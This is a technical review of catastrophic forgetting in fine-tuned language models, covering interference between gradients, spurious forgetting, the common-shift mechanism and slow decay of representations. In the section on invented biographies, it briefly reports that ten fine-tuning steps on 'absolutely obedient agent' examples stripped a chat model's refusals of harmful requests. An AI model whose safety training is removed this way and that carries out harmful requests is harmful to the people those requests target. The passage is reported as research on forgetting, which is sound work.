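# Catastrophic forgetting in fine-tuned language models: internal signs and detection without reading outputs

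## What forgetting means and what there is to inspect besides outputs

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training a neural network on new data. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts their best-known experiment, in which a small network learned the sums that contain a one and then trained on the sums that contain a two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training and to zero by the fifteenth. The word "catastrophic" distinguishes this loss from the gradual forgetting seen in people, who lose some of one list of word pairs when they learn a second.

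Developers pretrain a large language model on a huge body of general text, then fine-tune it on narrower data. In sequential fine-tuning, they train it on one dataset after another, usually without going back to the earlier ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned several models on five writing tasks in a row, from simplifying text to composing headlines, and tested their general abilities along the way. LLaMA-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects with four options per question, fell from 37.3% to 24.1%, about what guessing would give. Alpaca-7B, a version of the same model that had already been fine-tuned on varied instructions, fell less, from 39.3% to 29.9%. These models are small and old by now, but sequential fine-tuning is still in use. *Parameter Importance is Not Static*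 (2026) describes a sequence that runs from mathematics through code and logic to dialogue.

Researchers usually measure forgetting by taking the best accuracy a model ever reached on a task and subtracting its accuracy at the end of training, as Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026) do in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*. This definition doesn't specify how large the drop must be to count as catastrophic, or explain why it happened. A score at guessing level is equally consistent with a model that has lost its knowledge of chemistry and history and one that still stores that knowledge but no longer uses it to pick an answer. Distinguishing the two requires examining what the model computes between the question and the answer.

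### One token's path through the model

A model splits the prompt "The capital of France is" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. Each layer then computes a new vector for each token. These vectors, including the one from the table, are called hidden states. The first hidden state of the last token, "is", contains no information about France.

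Each layer of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, contains two blocks. The attention block gathers information from the hidden states of the token itself and the tokens before it, so here it can bring in something from "France". The feed-forward block then works on the token's own vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, stress that both blocks add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, layer ℓ computes

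$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

and after the last layer L the model turns the result into probabilities for the next token:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L)).$$

LN is normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Most current models also apply it to each block's input. W_U is the output head, the last linear map. It has one set of weights for each token in the vocabulary and uses those weights to compute a score, or logit, for that token. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

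The logit margin is the score of the correct token minus that of its strongest rival. Suppose the correct token, "Paris", scores 9 and its strongest rival, "Lyon", scores 6, giving a margin of 3. If fine-tuning changes the scores to 7 and 6.5, the margin drops to 0.5, but the top answer is still "Paris", so someone reading only the answers would not notice the change. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, use essentially this measure, computed over four candidate answers, and count a fact as forgotten once its margin falls below zero.

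Hidden states can also change a good deal without affecting the model's output. For example, doubling every number in the last hidden state leaves the output probabilities unchanged, because the final normalisation removes the difference in scale. A change in hidden states is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't establish damage on its own.

### What fine-tuning changes

In supervised fine-tuning, the training data contain the answers. Training lowers the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the supplied answer y for the prompt x. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward function scores them. Training then lowers the average of −A(x, y) log π(y|x), where the advantage A measures how far an answer's reward is above or below the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. This raises the probability of better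 answers and lowers the probability of worse ones.

The choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning affects how much a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used each method to train a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning left its scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning caused large drops in those scores for the same progress on the new tasks. They attribute the difference to the fact that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own samples, which tends to keep it near its old behaviour. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting under reinforcement learning.

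LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, reduces the number of values that fine-tuning has to train. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices B and A (this A is not the advantage), so that the model computes with W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a rank of 8, the additions have 65,536 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million, about 0.4%. The model can still forget even though W is fixed, because old prompts pass through W + BA just as new ones do. All the forgetting that Su and Zhang observed came from LoRA runs. Removing the additions restores the old model exactly.

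### Why new learning disturbs old abilities

One set of weights serves every task, so a change made for one task can alter the rest. The size of the effect, for a small step, follows from the gradients. The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A plain training step moves the weights against the gradient of the new loss, by a learning rate η. To first order, meaning that one treats the loss surface as flat over the length of the step, the old loss changes by

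$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the products. The old loss rises if the sum is negative, which Singh and colleagues call interference, and falls if the sum is positive, which they call synergy.

Suppose a model has two weights, the old gradient is (1, 0), the new gradient is (−0.5, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. The step adds 0.05 to the first weight and subtracts 0.1 from the second. The old loss depends only on the first weight, which both tasks use, and rises by 1 for each unit increase in that weight, so it rises by about 0.05. The formula gives the same result, since the dot product is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 1 = −0.5, and −0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.05. The new loss falls by about 0.125.

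One could also remove the conflicting part of the new gradient and step only along (0, 1). The old loss would then not change to first order, and the new loss would fall by 0.1 instead of 0.125. Several protective training methods are based on this tradeoff.

In real models, the sum runs over millions or billions of weights, and the products have mixed signs. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) computed the product for each weight in language models and found that 50% to 75% were negative. The positive products were generally too small to offset the negative ones, so the sum stayed below zero.

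The formula is quite reliable for single steps. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) fine-tuned small language models on one classification task after another and tracked the old loss along individual updates. Their regular sample of steps from two model families contained 19 large rises in the old loss that passed their numerical checks, and the first-order term dominated 17 of them.

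However, Ruscio and colleagues trained with Adam, a widely used optimiser whose steps combine the current gradient with a fading sum of earlier ones. The formula then holds for the step the optimiser takes, and the current gradient alone can be misleading. In all 13 runs that they replayed update by update, the current gradient on balance pushed probability back towards the old answers, while the stored gradients pushed it away. The old answers lost probability in every run, and checking only the current gradient would have missed this loss.

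The dot-product formula explains why interference happens, but its predictions are much worse over a whole run. Su and Zhang built a first-order model of fine-tuning by nudging the weights slightly and replaying the training. It predicted the effect of fresh nudges on each fact's margin, with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998, but five preregistered predictions of forgetting failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than the largest change on which they had checked the first-order model. The gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to the slope that far away.

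### Three meanings of "forgotten"

Behavioural forgetting means that a model's outputs no longer show an ability they showed before. Two competing explanations for it are loss of access and representational forgetting. In loss of access, the information is still stored but the model's ordinary outputs do not use it. In representational forgetting, the hidden states no longer carry the information the ability depended on.

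One model can go through all of this in a single run. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small transformer on passages in English or French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model showed behavioural forgetting: it had almost stopped writing French, and anyone who read its output would have concluded that it no longer knew the language.

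At this stage, the model still had its knowledge of French but had lost access to it. It could still use French sentences in the prompt to predict the English that followed, and it recovered the language immediately when the researchers put French back into the training data. A drop in performance that leaves the knowledge intact is called spurious forgetting.

After roughly a hundred steps, the hidden states for a coherent French sentence grew similar to those for the same sentence with its tokens shuffled, so the model was distinguishing meaningful French from shuffled French less and less. A French context now gave almost no help in predicting French, and relearning became markedly harder. This is representational forgetting. The similarity score alone would be weak evidence for it, since two sets of hidden states can be close together and still differ in small ways that a good classifier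 would detect. The case is convincing because the loss of useful context and the slower relearning began at about the same time.

This order may not always hold. Luo, Yang and colleagues cite earlier work by Davari and others in which the hidden states drifted considerably while performance on the old tasks held up. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the internal representations behind an ability are intact.

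### What "without reading outputs" can mean

Researchers usually test for forgetting by asking the model questions about what it learned earlier and grading its answers. "Without output inspection" can mean anything from not grading the answers to not running the model on any inputs. The levels below are ordered from loosest to strictest.

| What the inspector does without | What remains available | Example |
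|---|---|---|
| Generated answers | Old inputs with correct labels, hidden states, weights | Train a classifier to read the topic of a French text from hidden states |
| Labelled old-task data | Old inputs without labels, hidden states, weights | Compare the hidden states for the same French text before and after fine-tuning |
| All old inputs | New-task data, hidden states on that data, weights | Measure how far the hidden states for the new English text have moved |
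| All inputs | Weights only | Compute the distance between the old and the new weights |

The classifier in the first example is a linear probe, which requires old examples with the right labels. Comparing coherent with shuffled French in the bilingual model requires only French text, with no labels. Most methods in these grades also require two checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different moments in training. Representation drift is the change in hidden states for the same input between two checkpoints.

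Warning signs that can be checked without old inputs are useful because the original training data are often unavailable, and nobody can list everything a large model could do. Some of these signs don't require the fine-tuned model either. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traced forgetting mainly to the parts of the output head for tokens that are rare in the new data. For a given base model, counting the tokens in each candidate dataset was then enough to rank the datasets by risk before training.

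Weights alone take the least work to examine but are the hardest evidence to interpret. Luo, Lee and colleagues divided the distance between the new and the pretrained weights by the size of the pretrained weights. In the bilingual model, the growth of this ratio changed slightly at around step 100, close to the point where the French hidden states began to deteriorate. But because the ratio is one number for the whole network, someone who saw only that number could not tell that French was the ability affected.

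Measures built on output probabilities don't fit neatly into any of these grades. The logits are only one normalisation and one matrix multiplication away from the last hidden state, so the distinction between internal signals and outputs is slight here. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, run prompts from the new task through the old and the new model and compute the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Their method needs no old inputs and doesn't involve reading answers, but it still compares outputs. The interference formula is also a mixed case. The old loss depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct old answers, so computing its gradient requires labelled old data as well as output probabilities.

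Such measures can still show what can't be seen in a model's answers. Ruscio and colleagues track answer mass, the total probability a model gives to the old answers, separately from its ability to choose correctly among them. In one experiment, they taught Pythia-410M to label the sentiment of a text with one of two words, then trained it to sort news by topic using different words. Its accuracy on sentiment ended at zero in all three runs because a word outside the old pair always had the highest probability. When they restricted the choice to the two old words, the model picked the right one in 63%, 78% and 81% of cases.

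## How fine-tuning hides knowledge that is still stored

Ruscio and colleagues' Pythia model had stopped giving the kind of answer the sentiment task called for. A language model has to infer from the prompt what kind of answer fits, and fine-tuning can change that step without changing the knowledge needed to answer.

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) studied whether fine-tuning hides knowledge that the model still stores. The "inference" in the title is the model's inference of the task. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites this paper for the finding that a different prompt can restore a capability that seemed lost. Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so an ability that returns this way must still have been stored in them. Failing to find such a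 prompt doesn't show that the ability is gone, because the search may have missed one. *HyperRepair* (2026) lists the 2024 paper, along with later studies of function activation (whether a prompt still triggers the internal signal for a task) and task alignment, as evidence that some declines come from losing access to knowledge the model still has.

### Spurious forgetting in invented biographies

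Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. In their first example, which concerns safety training, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat initially refused every request in a set of harmful instructions. They then fine-tuned it for ten steps on ten examples of an "absolutely obedient agent", none of them explicitly toxic, and it failed to refuse 99.8% of the requests. Ten more steps on ten refusals to requests from a different source reduced that figure to 0.77%. This suggests that the safety training was still stored, but refusing is a simple habit, and ten examples might be enough to teach it from scratch.

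Facts about invented people make a stricter test, because one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. Zheng and colleagues trained a small language model on biographies of 100,000 such people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and workplace. They taught it to answer questions about these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new ones. The model's score on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of this last stage's 62,500 steps.

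To test whether the model still stored the old facts, they fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout the run for a single pass on half of the old questions, then tested each one on the other half. The recovered score was nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and still 96% at the end. A model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero, because the test questions were about people missing from this extra training. The comparison may even understate how much the model had kept, since the recovered scores count only complete answers, whereas the falling score was based only on an answer's first token.

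Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of task alignment, meaning the model's ability to apply what it knows to a given task. They formally define forgetting as spurious when performance on the old task falls, then returns to its original level after further training on data that contain none of the old knowledge. Recovery therefore shows that the knowledge survived. If performance does not recover, the knowledge may still be stored, because other training data might have worked.

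The drop doesn't seem to come from instability at the start of training. As the learning rate was lowered in steps, the drop came later, after about 200, 600 and 1,000 updates. It depended on the amount of new material and was not pronounced when each new task covered only 20 or 200 people.

### Near-orthogonal updates and frozen layers

Zheng and colleagues also compared the directions in which different stages of training changed the weights. The first 150 steps of training on the new people changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the earlier question-answering training, which fits the idea that these steps undid that training. Later steps changed the weights in very different directions, especially in the bottom layers, where the angle to the earlier changes was close to 90 degrees.

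They give a simple argument for why such changes can leave knowledge intact. Suppose a layer turns its inputs X into WX, and fine-tuning adds ΔW to the weights. If WᵀΔW = 0, the change in the output is orthogonal to every combination WXa of the old outputs:

$$(WXa)^\top(\Delta W X) = a^\top X^\top (W^\top \Delta W) X = 0.$$

For example, two inputs might originally give the outputs (2, 0) and (5, 0), and an update might add (0, 3) to both. The first number still separates the two inputs, so the information is still present. But a later layer that checks whether the first number is larger than the second would now get the wrong result for (2, 3), though its result for (5, 3) would not change.

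Zheng and colleagues prove their results only for stacked linear layers with residual connections, without attention or normalisation. Their condition also can't hold exactly for a square, invertible W unless ΔW is zero, so in a real network it is at best an approximation. Their argument explains how information can survive a change in the weights, but not why accuracy should fall as far as 10%.

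Keeping the old facts in use is much harder than showing that they survive. The disruption seemed to start in the bottom layers. Freezing the bottom seven, along with the table of token vectors, and stopping training once the model had learned the new people raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. The four other methods that stored no old data reached at most 23% when new-task accuracy was above 99%. Storing 20% of the old data and mixing it into training gave 77%.

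The best number of layers to freeze depends on the new task. In the safety experiment, freezing six layers held the rate of failed refusals to 1.15%, while freezing three left it at about 80%. When LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct was taught new facts over ten rounds, freezing one layer after the first round raised the share of successful edits from 62% to 71%, but freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51%.

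### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Zheng and colleagues had to retrain on old questions to recover the biographies. Palit and colleagues found a case in which old facts return while the model trains only on new ones. They also used invented biographies, and randomly split the possible answers for each attribute, such as birthplace or employer, into two halves.

| Set | People | Role | Source of the answers |
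|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | Old facts | First half |
| B | 2,000 | Old facts | Second half |
| B′ | 500 | New facts | Second half |
| C | 500 | New facts | Both halves |

They trained an eight-layer transformer on A and B together until it recalled every fact, then fine-tuned copies of it on either C or B′. The people in C and B′ had not appeared in the earlier training, so the two sets differed only in where their answers came from.

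Fine-tuning on C produced ordinary forgetting, in which recall of both A and B declined slowly and steadily. Fine-tuning on B′ left B mostly intact, but recall of A fell sharply to 12% before the model had learned most of the new facts. Recall of A then partly recovered as the model learned them, although no fact from A appeared in the training data, before gradually declining to 29% after 1,200 steps. This transformer had only attention blocks. In a version with feed-forward blocks, recall of A fell to 53%, rose to 93%, and then gradually declined to 75%.

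The recovery is strong evidence that the facts had survived, because the new data could not have taught them. Even at the lowest point, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in its own half for 86% of the facts in A, so the model was mainly failing to choose the right half to answer from.

### How learning new facts moves the old ones

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a much smaller network that stores pairs of keys and values. A key stands for the person and attribute in a question, and a value for the answer. Questions about hometowns all look much alike, so their keys should have something in common:

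$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i.$$

Here μ is a direction common to all keys, e_i is a random direction specific to fact i, and α sets how much structure the keys share. The network turns a key into a hidden state and then into probabilities over answers:

$$h_i = W_1 k_i, \qquad p_i = \text{softmax}(W_2\,\text{RMS}(h_i)).$$

RMS is a form of normalisation that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length, and W₂ is the output head.

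When the network trains on a new fact b, it moves that fact's hidden state against δ_b, the gradient of the fact's loss with respect to the hidden state. But W₁ serves every key, so the same update also moves the hidden state of each old fact a, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. For n new facts,

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b \cdot k_a)\,\delta_b \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta},$$

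where δ̄ is the average of the new facts' gradients. Random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the overlap between any two keys is close to α. All the old hidden states therefore move in the same direction at the same speed. Palit and colleagues call this the common shift.

Suppose that α is 0.5 and that two new facts have the gradients (−1, 0.4) and (−1, −0.4). The second components cancel, so the average gradient is (−1, 0), and each old hidden state moves by 0.5 along the first coordinate per unit of training time. Only the part of the gradient that the two new facts share affects the old facts.

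The new facts in B′ all have answers in the second half, so the shift raises the scores of that half. Suppose the correct answer to an old question from A is Boston, which scores 9, and its strongest rival in the second half is Denver, which scores 6. If the shift adds 4 to every answer in the second half, Denver scores 10 and the model wrongly answers Denver. Boston still scores higher than every other city in the first half. The facts in B largely avoid the collapse because the shift raises the scores of their correct answers along with those of rivals in the same half.

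With C, no such preference for one half develops. In the small network, drawing the new answers from both halves still moved the old hidden states together, and nearly as far. But the shift pushed A's scores towards the second half only a tenth as strongly, and the network forgot gradually instead of collapsing. Measuring only the size of the shift would have given almost the same warning sign in both cases.

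### Why normalisation withdraws the shift

Suppose a hidden state has a fact-specific part of length 1 and no shared part. If the common shift adds a shared part of length 1 at right angles to it, the vector's length becomes 1.41. Rescaling the vector to length 1 then shrinks the fact-specific part to 0.71. In the small network, the fact-specific parts of the old hidden states shrank by about a third at the lowest point of the collapse.

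At first, this shrinkage helps with the new facts, because the network has not yet been trained on these people and the fact-specific parts of their hidden states point strongly to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the people individually, those parts point to the right answers and the shift interferes. Training then reduces the shift for the new facts, and because the keys for old facts also contain μ, their hidden states move back too.

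Palit and colleagues put this into an equation. Let s be the length of the common shift and σ the length of the fact-specific part, which they take to be the same for all new facts. The shared margin γ_sh measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answer over the network's current prediction, and the individual margin γ_ind measures the same for the fact-specific direction. (Unlike the logit margin, both compare the correct answer with a probability-weighted average of all answers.) Then, approximately,

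$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}},$$

where d is the number of dimensions. Everything outside the inner brackets is positive, so the shift grows when σγ_sh is larger than sγ_ind and shrinks when it is smaller.

The shared margin starts out positive, which starts the shift. It soon falls to around zero, because the shared direction can move predictions into the correct half but can't separate the answers within it. From then on, the individual margin determines whether the shift grows or shrinks. For example, with σ = 1, s = 1 and γ_sh = 0, the expression in the brackets is 0.5 while γ_ind is −0.5, so the shift grows. When γ_ind reaches 0.5, the expression is −0.5 and the shift shrinks.

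Without normalisation, the equation reduces to ds/dt = αγ_sh. The shift then stops growing once γ_sh reaches zero, but no term reduces it. Consistent with this, the old facts in a simulated network without normalisation collapsed and never recovered. A fuller version of the equation, which does not assume that all new facts share the same s and σ, matched the measured shift to within 1% of its range.

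The collapse comes before the recovery because the network learns what the new facts share much faster than it learns each fact. A new fact's own gradient enters its hidden state with weight 1/n, where n is the number of new facts, while the average gradient enters with weight α. For 128 new facts and α = 0.5, the fact's own gradient has a weight of about 0.008. In the attention-only transformer, changing the learning rate and batch size moved the bottom of the collapse from step 34 to as late as step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts at that point. That share rose to 89% when there were 125 new people instead of 500, and the collapse was shallower.

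Recovery is incomplete partly because the force that reverses the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear, so some of the shift can remain. The output head also develops its own bias towards the new answers, and no comparable force removes it. Freezing the output head in the small network raised the recovered accuracy from 56% to 61%.

Meanwhile, each old hidden state also drifts in its own direction, towards the answers of new facts whose keys resemble its own. This drift causes the erosion and, unlike the common shift, keeps accumulating as long as the new facts produce errors. Luo, Lee and colleagues observed the slow decay both in their bilingual model and in transformers they trained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned with some of its rules deleted.

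### Taking the common shift away

If the common shift causes the collapse, removing it should bring the old facts back. Palit and colleagues tested this in the transformer by comparing the logits for each fact in A before and during fine-tuning. They averaged the changes across all facts about the same attribute and subtracted that average from each fact's logits. In the Boston example, this removes the 4 points that every answer in the second half had gained.

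With the correction, the collapse disappeared. In the attention-only model, recall of A stayed almost perfect at the point where it had previously fallen to 12%, leaving only the slow decline. In the version with feed-forward blocks, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%. Computing the correction requires old prompts and the earlier checkpoint but not the correct answers, which are needed only to check recall.

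Keeping only the part of the change shared across facts also produced a collapse and a recovery, but the collapse was shallower. This shared shift brings many facts close to the point where a wrong answer scores higher than the correct one, and the fact-specific drift then pushes some of them past it. The drift alone did not cause a collapse in either the attention-only model or the one with feed-forward blocks.

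Preventing the collapse doesn't prevent the erosion, however. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared direction from every training update in the small network, A never collapsed, but its accuracy after 5,000 steps was 45%, compared with 51% without the intervention. Similarly, mixing 16 of the 128 old facts into the training batches raised recall of the other 112 at its lowest point from 17% to 50%, but raised their final accuracy only from 54% to 62%.

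### A pretrained language model

These networks were built to meet the conditions of the theory, so Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model pretrained on real text. The old facts were 422 statements about things like manufacturers, headquarters and citizenship, and the model recalled 87% of them. They then fine-tuned the model on new facts about invented people or about real products whose manufacturers the model didn't know. No new answer began with the same token as an old one, so the new answers occupied a region that the old facts did not use.

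An old fact in a real model can come up in many different prompts, so there is no single group of hidden states to average over. The researchers edited the weights instead. For each of the 112 weight matrices in the transformer blocks, they took the difference between its current and original values and applied a singular value decomposition. The decomposition splits this difference into simple pieces, each mapping one input direction to one output direction, and ranks them by size. They subtracted the largest piece from the current weights. This piece held about 15% of the squared size of a typical update. As a control, they subtracted a random piece of the same size.

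| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, top direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, top direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

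The edit also removes some of what the model learned about the new facts, so Palit and colleagues checked whether it merely returns the model to an earlier point in training. For the real products, no point in the original run matched the edited model on both old and new facts. When the edited and unedited models both had 34% accuracy on the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model 73%. At 66%, the figures were 79% and 72%.

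Subtracting part of an update restores part of the old weights, so the edit might reinsert knowledge that fine-tuning had erased. The random control alone doesn't rule this out. But it would be surprising if one direction per matrix held hundreds of unrelated facts, and some of the old facts about the invented people came back during ordinary training, which didn't restore any of the old weights.

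### Why facts returned for invented people but not for real products

With invented people, OLMo 2 1B's recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly declined, as in the small networks. With real products, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. The edit still restored most of the lost recall, so much of the decline came from a shift that training never reversed.

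Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the new names help to predict the answers. They assigned employers, cities, citizenships and languages to the invented people at random, so nothing about a person helps to predict the answer. The shared direction can move the model towards the right group of answers but can't help it choose among them. Products do offer clues to their makers, as when a car model points to a carmaker. The shared direction therefore continues to help the model choose among the new answers, so training is likely to preserve it.

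In terms of the equation, γ_sh stays positive for the products. Once γ_ind is positive as well, the shift settles where the two terms balance, at

$$s^* = \frac{\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{sh}}}{\gamma_{\text{ind}}}.$$

With σ = 1 and γ_ind = 0.5, the shift approaches zero if γ_sh is zero, but approaches 0.5 if γ_sh is 0.25. Regularities that help a model learn new facts quickly may thus keep old facts hidden for longer. Real training data usually contain such regularities, so hidden knowledge may not return on its own.

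### Where the explanation may not hold

The only evidence for this mechanism in pretrained models comes from OLMo 2 1B and concerns the recall of short facts. The two new datasets also differ in more than the clues in their names. For example, one has four attributes per person, while the other has only the manufacturer of each product. A cleaner test would use the same products but shuffle their manufacturers, removing the clue without changing the names.

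It's also unclear how much of Zheng and colleagues' result the common shift explains. Palit and colleagues suggest that the shift may be one concrete form of the loss of task alignment. But Zheng and colleagues drew the answers for their new people from the same pools as for the old ones, so their data is more like C than B′. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, data like C led to slow forgetting, not the drop to 10% within 150 steps that Zheng and colleagues found. That fast drop may depend on training in separate stages, first on biographies and then on questions.

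Sometimes the weak directions of a weight update are the ones to remove, rather than the largest. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) repaired fine-tuned models of three and four billion parameters by keeping the strong directions and deleting the weak ones. On benchmarks where fine-tuning had lowered scores by at least three points, this recovered about 81% of the drop on average, and the models kept 97% of their accuracy on the new task. Training length may partly explain why the findings disagree. At the lowest point of the collapse in Palit and colleagues' transformer with feed-forward blocks, the effect of removing the top direction lined up closely with the common shift (a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction). After 1,200 steps, the match was much weaker (0.49), and by then the strongest direction may mostly carry the new task. This matters for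 monitoring forgetting from weight differences alone, because the strongest direction can reflect different changes at different points in training.

Some forgetting is probably real erasure. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) points out that a small model pretrained on a very large dataset may have no spare capacity, so it can't store new information without overwriting old information. A new prompt or brief retraining on other facts would not recover a fact lost this way.

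## How continued fine-tuning wears representations away

Some forgetting doesn't reverse. Palit and colleagues found that models slowly lost individual facts alongside the temporary collapse. Luo, Lee and colleagues tried to find out when such lasting damage begins and what causes it. With ordinary text, nobody knows exactly what a model's hidden states should contain, so they trained transformers on an artificial language whose rules they knew completely.

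### An artificial grammar with deleted rules

Each sequence in this language, the Random Hierarchy Model, starts as a single symbol. That symbol expands into an ordered pair of symbols, each of those expands into another pair, and after four rounds the result is a row of 16 symbols. The transformer sees only this last row, as tokens. The main version has 24 symbols, each with six possible expansions at each level.

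Suppose the symbol A can become BC, DA or any of four other pairs. These pairs are synonyms, because the rest of the sequence depends only on the A above them. No pair at a given level belongs to two symbols, so the tokens determine the whole tree.

Luo and colleagues pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this language for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol at every level and continued training on sequences from the smaller grammar. The deletion reduced the number of possible sequences from about 11 trillion to 344 million. All the remaining sequences were valid before, so the model had no new rules to learn. The deleted rules no longer appeared in the data, but the training had no special penalty for using them.

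To test whether the model still used the deleted rules, the researchers had it write 8,192 sequences at each checkpoint, reconstructed the trees and measured the share of expansions that came from a deleted rule. Before fine-tuning, this share was about half.

They also checked whether the hidden states still treated synonyms alike. They took a sequence x built from kept rules, swapped one expansion for a deleted synonym to get x′, and computed

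$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h(x)\cdot \hat h(x')\big].$$

Here ĥ is the hidden state from which the model predicts the last token, with each of its d numbers standardised, and 𝔼 is an average over many sequences. A q of 1 means the swap makes no difference. For comparison, q is also computed after replacing the symbol itself with a different one, which should change the hidden state. If q falls as low after the swap as it does after that replacement, the model no longer connects the deleted rule with its old meaning.

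The remaining measurement was the model's loss when deleted rules appeared only in the context. In these test sequences, 11 of the 15 expansions used deleted rules, but the four that led down to the last token used kept ones. The fine-tuned model should therefore still produce the correct last token, but predicting it well required interpreting the deleted rules before it.

### Suppression first, decay much later

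The share of deleted rules in the model's own sequences fell quickly from half to nearly zero. Rules at the bottom of the tree disappeared first and those at the top last. Throughout, q stayed close to 1, and the model predicted the last token about as well as the grammar allows, even when the context was full of deleted rules.

The value of q began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. The loss on sequences with deleted rules in the context began to rise at about the same time, so the model was losing something it had used as its hidden states changed. The representations at the three levels checked started to decay at similar times, although the model had learned the levels one after another during pretraining.

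The late damage can show up in what the model writes, but only with the right prompt. Luo and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, and had it write the rest. After the early suppression, the model usually wrote a second half that used kept rules and fitted the first. Much later, the second half often failed to fit, but almost only when the first half contained deleted rules.

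### Why the learning rate affects the two times differently

Luo and colleagues attribute the fast change to a persistent gradient and the slow one to noise. Each training step uses a small random batch, so its gradient differs from the average gradient over all the data. Once the model has adapted to the new data, the average gradient is close to zero, but the random differences keep moving the weights.

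Adam divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η, even if the gradient is tiny. Over t steps, a weight moves ηt if the steps all go the same way, but typically only about η√t if their directions are random, because random steps mostly cancel. After 100 steps, for example, these distances are 100η and about 10η.

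Let D₁ be the distance that suppresses the old behaviour and D₂ the distance at which the old representations fail. The two times are then

$$t_{\text{suppression}} \approx \frac{D_1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{decay}} \approx \left(\frac{D_2}{\eta}\right)^2.$$

Suppose that at some learning rate suppression takes 1,000 steps and decay takes 100,000. At a third of that rate, suppression takes three times as long (3,000 steps) and decay takes nine times as long (900,000 steps). The period in which the ability is hidden but still stored therefore becomes about nine times as long, even though training is only three times slower.

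The researchers tested this with learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00003. The suppression curves coincided when plotted against the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and the curves for q coincided when plotted against the number of steps multiplied by the rate squared. Late in training, the distance between the current and original weights also grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps, as expected from accumulated noise.

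### Removing the continued push against old rules

Cross-entropy loss might also explain the decay. The loss always falls further when a model makes absent tokens less likely, so fine-tuning keeps pushing against the deleted rules long after the model has stopped using them. This might eventually damage the hidden states.

To test this, Luo and colleagues changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose logit was already more than 8 below the highest, so training stopped pushing a token down once it was suppressed far enough. As expected, the share of deleted rules levelled off at a small value instead of continuing to fall. But q followed the same curve as in ordinary training, which rules out the continued push as the cause of the decay. Some other steady push might remain, but its effect should scale with 1/η, and the decay scaled with 1/η².

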